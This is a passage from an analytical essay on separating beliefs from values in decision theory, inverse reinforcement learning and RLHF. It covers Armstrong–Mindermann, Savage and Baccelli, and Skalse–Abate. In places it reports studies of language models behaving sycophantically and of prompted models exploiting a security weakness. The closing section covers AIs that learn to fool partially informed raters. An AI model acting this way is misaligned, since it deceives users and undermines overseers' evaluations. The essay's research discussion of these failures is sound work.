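The agent stops following π if it comes to expect almost no reward from it. If the agent cares only about the next reward, the threat of hell can't deter it, and it learns to predict the digits properly. A Bayesian agent also learns to act optimally if it looks ever further ahead and considers only environments in which it can recover from any mistake. Leike and Hutter call the priors that trap the agent "unnatural", though nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. They have shown that correct rewards and ideal reasoning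 don't guarantee good behaviour, but not that agents are likely to have such priors.

### Sycophancy and deception in language models

In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply Berk–Nash equilibrium and a later extension of it to language models. They argue that deception and *sycophancy* (agreeing with users who are wrong) can both be rational given a model's false beliefs.

In one account of sycophancy, an agent can either agree with a user's mistake or correct it, and it assumes that the chance of approval for agreeing and the chance for correcting add up to 100 per cent. Suppose users actually approve of agreement 60 per cent of the time and of correction 90 per cent. An agent that starts by agreeing sees 60 per cent approval, infers that correcting would get 40, and keeps agreeing. An agent that starts by correcting sees 90 per cent, infers that agreeing would get 10,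 and keeps correcting. If users instead approve of agreement 20 per cent of the time and of correction 40 per cent, the agent keeps switching, because whichever it is doing looks worse than the alternative. The agent is sure to end up honest only if users approve of correction more than half the time and of agreement less than half.

Xu and colleagues compare this agent with one that knows both probabilities and is honest whenever honesty wins more approval. The comparison exaggerates the effect of misspecification. An agent that treated the two probabilities as independent would also be stuck if it had never tried correcting anyone and thought that doing so would win approval 40 per cent of the time.

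In their first experiment, the researchers told six models, including GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score" and to learn from past scores what earned approval. Each run had 50 steps, with the last ten interactions included in the prompt. The researchers varied the probability of approval for honesty and for agreement, each from 0 to 1. The models were nearly always honest when only honesty usually won approval, and mostly sycophantic when only agreement did. When both usually won approval, results varied widely between runs, and some models got stuck agreeing. The models switched between honesty and agreement most often when neither usually won approval.

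This pattern fits the theory, but it doesn't show that the models believed the two probabilities added up to 1. A much simpler rule, repeating an answer that scored 1 and switching after a 0, would produce all four results without any such belief. Because the history was short, a model that had agreed ten times in a row also had no record of how corrections had scored. And when agreement won more approval, a model that agreed was doing what the prompt asked. A better test would show a model a history in which agreement won approval six times out of ten, then ask how likely a correction is to win approval. If the model believes the two probabilities add up to 1, it should answer 40 per cent.

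The second experiment was a security game. Models earned 10 for honest reporting, while exploiting a weakness earned them 100 if they weren't caught and lost them 100 if they were. Exploiting has the higher average payoff if the chance of getting caught is below 45 per cent. One prompt told the models that the risk was under 10 per cent and that "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". They exploited the weakness almost every time, even when they were certain to get caught. With a prompt that put the risk above 90 per cent, they almost never did, even when there was no risk. A third prompt told them to estimate the risk from experience but keep the estimate between 10 and 60 per cent. They exploited less as the true risk rose, but often didn't stop when it passed 45 per cent.

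Xu and colleagues wrote these beliefs into the prompts, so the experiment shows only that models act on beliefs they are told to hold. The optimistic prompt also cast the model as a "Red Team hacker", and the pessimistic one said "Safety is your highest priority", which is a value, not a belief. Neither result shows that a model without such a prompt would deceive people because it misjudges the risk.

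They recommend designing agents that cannot believe that deception is safe. But such an agent would still value successful deception at 100 and honesty at 10, which is a value error by its designers' standards. Only a false belief about the risk would stop it from deceiving, so its behaviour would get worse if it learned that the risk was low.

### What breaks a trap, and what it costs

Forced exploration works well against the simplest trap. If the agent has to try the unfamiliar option once, it expects to lose 2 but gains 3, and it can gain 3 again in every later round. Exploration is more dangerous where mistakes are permanent. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an agent with added exploration whose average shortfall from the best possible value shrinks to zero whatever its prior. To do this, it must take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can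 also meet this standard by getting stuck in a bad situation, because no agent could do better from there. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions a different method, Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its credences and acts for a while as if it were true. An agent that is 99 per cent sure of hell would ignore the threat about one time in a hundred.

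Exploration alone doesn't correct a misspecified model. At the lower stakes, the overconfident manager's best-fitting estimate of the team lies between −0.67 and −2 however much he delegates, while the true value is 0. The instructor already uses both praise and criticism, and their effects still appear to differ. That apparent difference would disappear if she chose between them by tossing a coin, but it would start to return once she went back to choosing based on performance.

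Outside evidence can be easier to get, because someone who has tried the option worth 8 can tell the agent about it. But the agent has to trust the source, and it will interpret what it hears using its other beliefs. In Heidhues and colleagues' model, a smoker who learns of a new health risk cuts down less than he expected to and concludes that he must enjoy smoking more than he thought. Telling people about their own biases works better in the model, because it corrects the belief that caused their other false beliefs. No message can free AIXI from a dogmatic prior while it follows π, because the hell hypothesis predicts exactly the same messages as the ordinary mixture.

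A wider set of hypotheses would correct the instructor's belief. Esponda and Pouzo note that if she allowed for regression to the mean, she would learn that her feedback has no effect. But a wider set takes more data and computation to sort through, and makes it easier to mistake noise for a pattern. It may also require exploration. If the manager admitted that his ability might be 0, his first output of 0 would fit two explanations equally well: he and the team are both at 0, or he is at 1 and the team is at −0.67. He could test them by cutting delegation to −1, which would give an output of −0.5 under the first explanation and 0.17 under the second. If the first is right, the test would lower his output by 0.5.

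## Why choices alone cannot show whether beliefs or values are at fault

When Fred asks for box A, an onlooker who knows that the diamond is in box B can't tell whether he wants the diamond and wrongly believes it is in A, or wants the empty box and correctly believes the diamond is in B. If he is equally confident of his belief in both cases, asking for A has the same expected utility on either explanation. But a friend should hand him box B if he wants the diamond and box A if he wants the empty one.

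In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a poker game in which the same choice fits two different combinations of beliefs and values. Alice has a very strong hand, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two missing tens. He has been playing with great confidence, but Alice stays in. She may want the money and judge from the cards that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he has the tens.

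Watching more choices can help show whether beliefs or values are at fault, but only if we make assumptions about the agent. Fred could choose again with both boxes open, and Alice could play a hand in which she knew Bob's cards. These tests work if Fred and Alice believe what they see and still want what they wanted before. We make such assumptions about people without noticing, and Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that no amount of observation can replace them.

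### What bets reveal

Economists ran into the same problem when they tried to measure people's beliefs by watching them bet. Suppose Nora and Ben are each offered small bets on whether they will get ill this year. Nora thinks the chance is 0.5, and a pound is worth the same to her whether she is ill or well. Ben thinks the chance is 0.2, but a pound would be worth four times as much to him if he were ill, because he would need it for treatment.

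| | Credence in illness | Utility of £1 if ill | Utility of £1 if well | Value now of £1 to be paid if ill | Value now of £1 to be paid if well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 10 | 2.5 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 |

Only the last two columns affect which bets they take, so Nora and Ben will accept and refuse exactly the same ones, however many we offer. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives the general form. Let *p*(*s*) be a person's credence in state *s*, *f*(*s*) what a bet pays in that state, and *u* the utility of the payment. For any other probabilities *q*, provided none of the probabilities is zero, the expected utility of the bet is

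Σ *p*(*s*) *u*(*f*(*s*)) = Σ *q*(*s*) × [*p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*)] *u*(*f*(*s*))

So we can attribute almost any beliefs to the person if we rescale the utilities to match. To get Ben's utilities, we multiply Nora's utility of 4 by 0.5/0.2 for illness and by 0.5/0.8 for health, which gives 10 and 2.5.

The difference between them matters as soon as their beliefs change. Suppose an insurance policy costs £1 if they stay well and leaves them £10 better off if they fall ill. Both buy it, since each believes its expected utility is 10 × 2 − 2 = 18. But the true chance of illness is only 0.05, which makes the policy's expected utility 0.05 × 40 − 0.95 × 4 = −1.8 for Nora and 0.05 × 100 − 0.95 × 2.5 = 2.6 for Ben. So Nora bought it only because her belief was false. Ben was wrong about the chance too, but he would have bought the policy anyway. We could not have learned from their earlier bets whose purchase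 would be a mistake.

Some economists have given up trying to separate beliefs from utilities, because the product of probability and utility is enough to predict many kinds of behaviour. That is reasonable if beliefs will stay the same, but it doesn't help someone who wants to correct a false belief or work out what a person would choose without it. Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, warns that an insurer that describes a customer's present choices correctly, but is wrong about the probabilities the customer assigns, may misjudge how the customer will respond to new information. It may then offer a policy that the customer accepts but that gives them no reason to take the precautions the insurer expects.

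### Savage's theorem and Mr Smith's bets

Cases like this are compatible with a theorem that the statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954, though it seems to rule them out. Savage showed that if a person's preferences among bets satisfy certain postulates, we can describe the person as maximising expected utility with exactly one set of probabilities, provided we assume that an outcome has the same utility in every state. Nora fits that assumption and Ben doesn't, but because they choose alike, Savage's method would give both of them a credence of 0.5.

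In *Subjective Expected Utility with State-Dependent but Action/Observation-Independent Preferences*, Drèze (2018) explains that decisions in standard models depend only on the products of probabilities and utility scales. In *Probabilities and Beliefs*, Karni (1996) calls Savage's assumption a "tacit convention" that Savage's postulates do not imply. Karni (2008) adds that no choice could refute the assumption, and that imposing substantive restrictions for mathematical elegance "is not good scholarship".

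The best-known example comes from the economist Robert Aumann's *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, published in 1987. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) imagines that Mr Smith is a surgeon, that his wife wants his expert opinion, and that a decision theorist tries to infer it from his bets. Suppose he thinks her chances are even. If he would enjoy money only half as much after her death, he will value a bet on her death half as much as one on her survival, and the decision theorist, using Savage's method, will conclude that he puts her chance of survival at two in three. If he would be too devastated to care about money, a bet on her death will be worth nothing to him, and the decision theorist will conclude that he is certain she will live. His choices satisfy all of Savage's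 postulates in both cases. Relying on the decision theorist's conclusion, Mrs Smith might agree to the operation because she wrongly believes her husband is optimistic.

Sometimes the choices do reveal that something is wrong. Suppose Mr Smith would become more cautious if his wife died, so that the utility of money to him would be its square root instead of its amount. He gives her death a chance of 0.5 and one particular way of surviving a chance of 0.1, and he can bet on either. For a prize of £100 he prefers to bet on the survival, because 0.1 × 100 = 10 is more than 0.5 × √100 = 5. For a prize of £9 he prefers to bet on her death, because 0.5 × √9 = 1.5 is more than 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. He seems to change his mind about which is likelier when the prize changes, which violates one of the postulates.

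Savage answered that the outcomes need a fuller description, because Mr Smith is choosing between outcomes such as "£50 and the operation has failed", not just sums of money. Baccelli objects that the method would then require asking Mr Smith about impossible bets, including one that leaves him with £50 and a successful operation even if his wife dies.

It can also be unclear what we should treat as having constant value. Baccelli's 2019 paper uses an example from earlier work about exchange rates. Suppose a dollar will be worth one euro if a certain event happens and half a euro if it doesn't, and someone is indifferent between winning $100 if it happens and $100 if it doesn't. If we assume that a dollar is equally valuable to her either way, her credence in the event is 1/2. If we instead assume that a euro is equally valuable to her either way, her credence is 1/3.

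Choices can separate beliefs from utilities in some circumstances. If a doctor tells Nora and Ben that their chance of illness is 0.05, and they believe it, Nora will stop buying the insurance and Ben will keep buying it. Actions that change the odds, such as going on a diet, can also help. Drèze describes a sailor who may meet no storm, a storm that does minor damage, or one that breaks his mast. Taking on a crew changes the relative odds of the two kinds of damage, and tomorrow's forecast changes the odds of a storm. Neither is enough alone, but together they let a decision theorist work out the sailor's probabilities and utility scales, assuming that hiring a crew doesn't change how much money is worth to him in each outcome. Baccelli says that without an assumption of this kind the problem is hopeless in all the standard frameworks.

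### Planners and rewards

Nora, Ben and Mr Smith all do what they think best, but Armstrong and Mindermann do not assume that an agent does this. They study *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a machine infers what an agent wants from what the agent does. A *reward function* *R* gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. A *planner* *p* turns a reward function into a *policy*, a rule for acting in every situation. The planner therefore contains everything between what a person wants and what they do, including false beliefs, biases and limited foresight. A planner and a reward function fit a person with policy π if *p*(*R*) = π.

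Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the machine already has the person's whole policy and a model of how the environment works. It can therefore predict everything the person will do, and watching them would add no information. They then prove a "no free lunch" theorem: for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce the same policy whatever its reward function is. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

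All of these explanations fit Fred's request for box A:

| What Fred wants | How he chooses | What a helper should do |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond | Does what he thinks best, believing the diamond is in A | Give him box B |
| The empty box | Does what he thinks best, believing the diamond is in B | Give him box A |
| Nothing | Would ask for A whatever he wanted | Nothing |
| To ask for A | Does what he wants most | Let him ask |
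| Not to ask for A | Does what he wants least | Stop him from asking |
| The empty box | Does what he thinks worst, believing the diamond is in A | Give him box A |

The explanations in which Fred wants nothing, wants to ask for A, or wants not to ask for A are what Armstrong and Mindermann call *degenerate* pairs, which can be constructed for any policy. If Fred wants nothing, or wants only to ask for A, he never chooses badly, so he can't make a belief error. The last row of the table reverses both parts of the first, so that Fred wants the opposite and does the opposite of what would get it.

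A helper who can't rule out any reward function risks a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann take the size of this loss from a theorem that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 about agents that receive a corrupted reward signal. The *regret* of a policy is its decision loss, measured by a given reward function. Whatever policy π the helper follows,

max over *R* of Reg(π, *R*) ≥ ½ × (the largest regret of any policy under any reward function)

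Suppose a robot must give Fred one of two boxes, each worth between −1 and 1 to him. The most he can lose is 2, which happens if he gets a box worth −1 when the other is worth 1. He could lose that much if the robot always gives him box A. If the robot tosses a coin, his expected loss is at most 1, and no other policy can guarantee less. His average loss could be much smaller, though, if some reward functions are far more likely than others.

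### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists always have many hypotheses that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether it would pick out the right planner and reward function. They measure the complexity of a pair by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue as follows:

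1. Anyone who has a pair that fits can get the person's policy by applying the planner to the reward function. So no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Anyone who has a program for the policy can build each degenerate pair by adding a few lines. For example, they can write a planner that always returns the policy and combine it with a reward of zero.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.
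4. Reversing a pair takes only two minus signs, so the true pair and its reverse are about equally simple.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate pairs fit. They also prove the third and fourth steps, but only for programming languages in which the operations used in the proof are short, and they leave it to intuition how short is short enough. Someone could invent a language in which the true pair is a single 0 and every other pair is extremely long, but this objection is weak in practice because ordinary languages can express these operations in a few lines.

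They further claim that any pair we would find reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against the true pair. They call this a conjecture and support it informally. A reasonable pair has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, both between cultures and within them. The conjecture is plausible, but the claim in the paper's title doesn't depend on it. If the true pair is only as simple as its reverse, we can't use simplicity to tell whether Fred wants the diamond or wants to avoid it.

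Other measures of simplicity do little better. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves the pair in which the person wants nothing among the simplest. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture of them, such as one in which the person wants nothing in half of all situations and, in the other half, wants to do exactly what they do. It wouldn't exclude the reversed pair either, since reversing both parts leaves them about as complex as before.

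### Small errors in the assumed planner

Working algorithms avoid the theorem by assuming a planner. A common choice is *Boltzmann rationality*, in which a person takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × the action's value). The person usually does what is best but sometimes makes mistakes, and makes fewer when β is higher. Nobody thinks this describes people exactly, so it matters how much harm a small inaccuracy in the assumed planner does.

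Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between the true and the inferred reward function on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0 the two functions rank all policies the same way, at about 0.5 they are unrelated, and at 1 they rank all policies in opposite orders. An error in β is harmless, because β affects how often the person makes mistakes and not which actions are better. But Skalse and Abate prove that the algorithm can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 if it is even slightly wrong about how much the person discounts the future.

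Suppose a traveller can go straight to her destination or stop somewhere on the way. Any reward function can be altered by adding 900 for reaching the stop and subtracting 1,000 for the leg after it. The algorithm assumes that she gives the next step 0.9 of the weight of the present one, so under that assumption the changes cancel out (900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0), and her choices can't distinguish the altered reward function from the original. If her real figure is 0.89, the changes make the detour worth 10 more to her, which could turn her least favourite route into her favourite. Larger changes would make a larger difference.

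The same limit applies if the algorithm is wrong about the effects of the person's actions, and this includes cases where the person has false beliefs about those effects. In a version of Skalse and Abate's example, a man is crossing a floor marked in squares. He thinks the floor is slippery, so a step right is equally likely to take him straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One possible reward function gives him 1 for each of these moves. Another gives him −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If both give the opposite rewards for moves to the left, he will behave identically under either. But the floor is dry, and every step goes straight. Going right therefore earns more under the first reward function and going left earns more under the second, so an algorithm that assumes he knows the floor is dry may infer the opposite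 of what he wants.

Skalse and Abate also show that a tiny error in the observed behaviour can make the inferred reward function almost the opposite of the true one. This can happen, for instance, when a person barely prefers one action to another and so behaves almost like someone with the opposite preference.

These are all worst-case results, in which a single pair of reward functions that could be confused with each other counts as a failure. Skalse and Abate accept that an algorithm might do better if it could exclude some reward functions in advance. For example, it could rule out a reward function that gives someone 900 for a stop and then takes away 1,000 for leaving it, but this would add another assumption about what people want.

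### The assumptions people make about each other

Armstrong and Mindermann consider the objection that people read each other successfully every day, and often agree about what someone wants and where he has gone wrong. They reply that their theorem applies to human observers too, so people who agree must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. Agreement alone doesn't show that these assumptions are true, because people who shared a false one would also agree. The person concerned usually confirms our reading, which is better evidence. Fred groans when he opens box A, for example, but to count this as confirmation we have to assume that a groan means disappointment.

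With a few assumptions, we can work out what Fred wants. If he cares about what is in the boxes and not about the words he says, we can rule out that he simply wants to ask for A, or wants not to. If he wants something and generally tries to get it, we can also rule out that he wants nothing or deliberately chooses what he wants least. He must then want either the diamond or the empty box. We can find out which by opening both boxes in front of him and letting him choose again, as long as he believes what he sees and his wants don't change.

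These assumptions don't help with Mr Smith, who wants ordinary things and does what he thinks best. We would also have to know how much he would care about money if his wife died. Some algorithms add assumptions that let them estimate both what someone believes and what they want. Some researchers also use evidence other than choices, such as what people say they believe.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the assumptions "normative" and compare their theorem to Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison is loose, because what a person wants is a fact about that person. There is presumably a true answer to how much Mr Smith would care about money as a widower, even if we can't infer it from his bets. The same goes for whether Fred believes what he sees.

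Other assumptions look more like value judgements. Someone who offers more for a box of chocolates after thinking about a high number may be showing a bias, or may really want the chocolates more at that moment. Even a full account of what happened in her head might not settle this, because the answer depends partly on which influences we choose to count as part of what she wants.

The same difficulty is more serious with manipulation. Suppose a machine shows a man a manipulative advertisement and he buys the product. Perhaps the advertisement made him want it, or perhaps his wants are unchanged and it overrode his judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann propose that a machine overrides a person's reward function if it puts him in a situation where his behaviour leads to high regret by that function. We therefore have to decide what the man wants before we can say whether the machine manipulated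 him. By their definition, a machine also overrides a person's reward function if it merely fails to make him perfectly rational, so a machine that served his wishes would have a reason to take control away from him. They acknowledge that their mathematics does not yet capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination". Someone who thinks the man should be left to make his own mistakes is relying on a value that the man's choices may not reveal.

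## Inferring beliefs and values together from behaviour

Anyone who wants to infer both a person's beliefs and their values has to assume something about how the two produce behaviour. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives a simple case. Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and believe that the can contains tuna. The usual way to weigh such explanations has three steps, each with its own assumption:

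1. List the possible combinations of wants and beliefs and give each a prior probability. This assumes that the true combination is on the list.
2. State how likely each combination is to produce each action. This is the planner, and it usually assumes that people mostly do what they think best.
3. Watch the person and update by Bayes' rule, assuming that their wants and beliefs stay the same (or change in a way the planner allows for).

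In symbols, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

P(wants, beliefs | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | wants, beliefs) × P(wants, beliefs)

Suppose 20 per cent of shoppers prefer anchovies, the rest prefer tuna, and 5 per cent of each group mistake one can for the other. Out of 100 shoppers, 19 will take anchovies because they want them and 4 will take them by mistake. So if Ben takes anchovies, the chance that he wants them is 19 in 23, or 83 per cent. But if we know Ben and would have put that chance at 1 per cent before he reached for the can, the same calculation gives an 84 per cent chance that he has made a mistake. Both explanations predict what he did, so their relative probability depends only on the prior.

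### False beliefs and temptation

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, applied this method to simulated people who may have false beliefs and may also give in to temptation. They modelled temptation by *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides the value of a reward *d* days away by 1 + *kd*. If *k* is 1, £100 today beats £110 tomorrow (100 against 55), but £110 in 31 days beats £100 in 30 (3.44 against 3.23). Someone who plans to wait for the £110 will therefore switch to the £100 when day 30 arrives. Only some of the simulated people foresee such changes of mind.

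These people walk around a small grid looking for somewhere to eat. One of them walks to a vegetarian cafe by a long route that avoids a donut shop and passes a closed noodle shop. He may have been avoiding the donuts, or he may have wanted noodles and believed that the noodle shop was open. The algorithm keeps both explanations and works out how his beliefs and wants are connected. If he was confident that the shop was open, he probably likes noodles a lot. If he knew it was closed, his route is no evidence of whether he likes noodles.

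Evans and colleagues then compared the algorithm with human judges. They told 120 people that the walker knew which restaurants were open, and showed them earlier trips that suggested he preferred the cafe. These people rated temptation, or the avoidance of it, as the best explanation. Another 71 people got neither clue and wrote their own explanations. Many suggested a false belief, and their three most common types of explanation were also the three that the algorithm rated highest.

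In the last experiment, 50 people saw a drawn character go to a donut shop twice and a cafe once. The algorithm gave a probability of 0.59 that he preferred the cafe, because he had gone out of his way to avoid the donuts on one trip and might have given in to temptation on the others. Of the 50 people, 54 per cent also thought he preferred the cafe, but the margin of error was 7 points, so they could have been evenly split. The comparison also can't show that either the algorithm or the people were right, because the character was fictional and had no real preference.

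### Learning a person's mistaken picture of the world

Another approach is to find out what someone believes in situations where we already know what they want. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (*Where Do You Think You're Going?*, 2018) first watched people carry out tasks with known goals and looked for beliefs about the effects of their actions that would make their behaviour nearly optimal. They then used those beliefs to infer what the same people wanted in new tasks. The method assumes that people plan well given their beliefs, that those beliefs don't change, and that the algorithm has an accurate model of the world.

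In one simulation, a user moved around a 7 × 7 grid with four buttons but was wrong about which button did what. A single known goal would not be enough to identify the user's beliefs, because any behaviour would make sense if the user expected every button to lead straight to the goal. That explanation fails when there are several goals. Reddy and colleagues' two-stage algorithm first learned the user's beliefs and could then infer accurate rewards from the misguided behaviour, whereas a standard method that assumed the user's beliefs were true could not. A method that estimated beliefs and rewards at the same time beat random guessing but did much worse than the two-stage algorithm.

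They also tested 12 people on *Lunar Lander*, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often, and their choices would have made more sense in a slower version of the game. The researchers built an assistant that worked out where a player expected each action to take the craft, then chose the action that would really take it there. With this help, the players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their agreement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7.

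It is less clear that false beliefs caused the crashes. A player who understood the game perfectly but reacted too slowly might also play as if the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues also acknowledge that people may plan with a simplified picture of a world they understand. The assistant could help in either case, but telling players the true speed would help only those who were wrong about it.

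When we don't know anyone's goals, an algorithm needs some other way to tell "truly high reward" from "falsely optimistic" beliefs, as *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes the problem. The paper's algorithm estimates a person's goals and beliefs together and includes a number, λ, for how accurate we think those beliefs are. The higher λ is, the more closely the inferred beliefs must match what happened after each action. This reduces the ambiguity, but a high λ also makes the algorithm attribute odd behaviour to unusual goals, which is wrong if the person was mistaken.

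### Learning the biases instead of assuming them

Researchers can try to learn the planner from data instead of choosing it in advance. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people turn rewards into actions, then inferred their rewards from their actions. They used 8,000 demonstrations on 14 × 14 grids, each with seven rewarding or harmful squares. Moves sometimes slipped sideways, and some of the simulated people had false beliefs about how likely this was. Overconfident people underestimated the chance of slipping, while underconfident people overestimated it.

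In one version, the network learned the planner from 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, and the researchers inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. They scored each method by how much of the best possible reward an agent would earn if it planned with the inferred rewards:

| Simulated people | Assuming they choose perfectly | Assuming they choose noisily | Learning the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
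| Average of all 12 types | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% |
| Overconfident | 87.5% | 70.7% | 82.1% |
| Overconfident and noisy | 7.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% |
| Underconfident | 88.0% | 74.7% | 86.7% |
| Underconfident and noisy | 86.7% | 91.3% | 91.2% |

Learning did best on average, but for people with false beliefs it did slightly worse than the better of the two fixed assumptions. It is still the safer choice for someone who doesn't know whether the people are noisy. Learning helped most with noisy people who discounted hyperbolically.

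Using a neural network also reduced performance. For people who chose perfectly, an exact planner earned 98.1 per cent and the learned planners about 87. The exact planner still earned 97.5 per cent with overconfident people, although it made no allowance for their overconfidence. This suggests that false beliefs were easy to handle in this test. A person who misjudges the risk of slipping takes a different route but usually heads for the same square, and an agent that knows the best square can plan its own route there.

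Shah and colleagues also tried a version without known rewards. They first trained the network on simulated people who chose perfectly, then adjusted it to fit the biased ones. This version averaged about 86 per cent. Without the initial training it earned at most 2.6 per cent, as we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the method then included no assumption that people try to get what they want.

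If we know someone's bias, it can even make their wants easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person standing near a hole, with rewards of different sizes in two directions. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the move doesn't show which reward they want. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

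### Choosing between clips

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a common way to train AI systems, people compare examples of what an AI did instead of demonstrating a task themselves, and an algorithm infers a reward function from their choices. Here too, a false belief that influences someone's choices can be mistaken for one of their values.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) discusses a robot looking for treasure on a grid, and a person who wrongly thinks the left edge wraps round, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. The problem can be shown with a single row of squares numbered 1 to 6, where the robot starts in square 2, the treasure is in square 6, and the robot loses one point for each step until it reaches the treasure. In clip A, the robot takes one step left, and in clip B, it takes two steps right. Someone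 who knows there is a wall on the left will prefer B, but someone who thinks the row wraps round will prefer A, because she thinks the robot is now one step from the treasure.

Let *r*(*s*, *a*) be the reward for action *a* in square *s*, *V*(*s*) the total reward the person expects from square *s* onwards, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) what she expects if the robot first takes action *a*. Researchers have proposed three formulas for the score a person gives a clip that ends in square *s*_*T*:

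- The *partial return*, Σ *r*(*s*, *a*), counts only the rewards in the clip.
- The *cumulative advantage*, Σ [*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)], counts how far each move falls short of the best one available.
- The *bootstrapped return*, Σ *r*(*s*, *a*) + *V*(*s*_*T*), adds what she expects after the clip to the rewards in it.

| Score | A, if she knows of the wall | B, if she knows of the wall | A, if she thinks it wraps | B, if she thinks it wraps |
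|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Cumulative advantage | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Bootstrapped return | −6 | −4 | −2 | −4 |

The partial return doesn't depend on her beliefs, so it wrongly predicts that she will choose A even if she knows about the wall. The other two scores predict her choice correctly in both cases, but an algorithm would infer different things about what she wants depending on which of the two it used.

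Suppose a person judging clips of a robot thinks the row wraps round, but the algorithm's model correctly includes a wall at the left edge. If the algorithm uses cumulative advantage, it interprets her judgements as if she knew about the wall. Her approval of moves to the left then makes sense only if she likes something at the left edge, so the algorithm mistakes her false belief for a value and infers a reward there. A robot trained on that reward will push against the wall for ever. An algorithm that uses the partial return can make a similar mistake, because it has to explain all her choices by rewards within the clips.

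With the bootstrapped return, the algorithm can attribute her high hopes for square 1 to *V* instead of *r*, because it estimates the two separately and her false belief affects only *V*. Her choices can help separate them. Suppose one clip goes from square 2 to 1 and back through 2 to 3, and another goes straight from 2 to 3. Both end in square 3, so *V* is the same and cancels out. She will prefer the direct route because its reward is −1 instead of −3. If she had chosen clip A because she liked square 1 for its own sake, she would have preferred the detour.

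Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works in general, given two axioms:

1. Some reward function ranks whole futures, and gambles between them, as the person does, with more expected total reward being better.
2. The person imagines some way in which events will continue after a clip, and prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines following from it. What she imagines must settle into the same long-run pattern wherever it starts.

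The *alignment theorem* has two parts. First, there is a pair of functions, *r* and *V*, whose bootstrapped return ranks clips as the person does. Second, in any such pair, *r* ranks whole futures as she does. The future she imagines doesn't have to be accurate, because it can affect *r* only by adding the same constant to every reward, which doesn't change the ranking. The condition about the long-run pattern guarantees this.

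One test of the method used a 5 × 5 grid and two simulated people who wanted the robot to reach the same corner. One knew about the walls, and the other thought the grid wrapped around. The algorithm recovered the same reward function from both, but it needed about 15,000 choices between two clips from each person to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned faster when both clips ended in the same square.

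The simulated people chose by bootstrapped return, so the experiment doesn't show that real people do. It matters whether real people judge a clip by what they see happen or by what they expected to happen. If a clip shows the robot pushing left from square 1, hitting the wall and staying where it is, someone who judges by the result will see a wasted step, but someone who judges by cumulative advantage and still thinks the row wraps round will call it a perfect move. Marklund and Van Roy show that if people choose in the second way, even an algorithm that uses the bootstrapped return will learn to push against the wall. Watching the clip might also teach the person that the wall is there, but the model treats her beliefs as fixed.

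### Raters who see only part of what happened

People who rate an AI's work may also be wrong about what it did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recalls a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The raters watched on video and sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball when the hand was only in front of it, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour with good ratings.

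Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse RLHF when the rater sees only part of what happened. The rater forms a belief about the rest and prefers whatever has the higher expected value given that belief. But standard RLHF treats the rating as a judgement of what really happened, so the AI learns to do what looks best to the rater. The rater's belief error thus gives the AI the wrong goal, which is a value error by the rater's standards.

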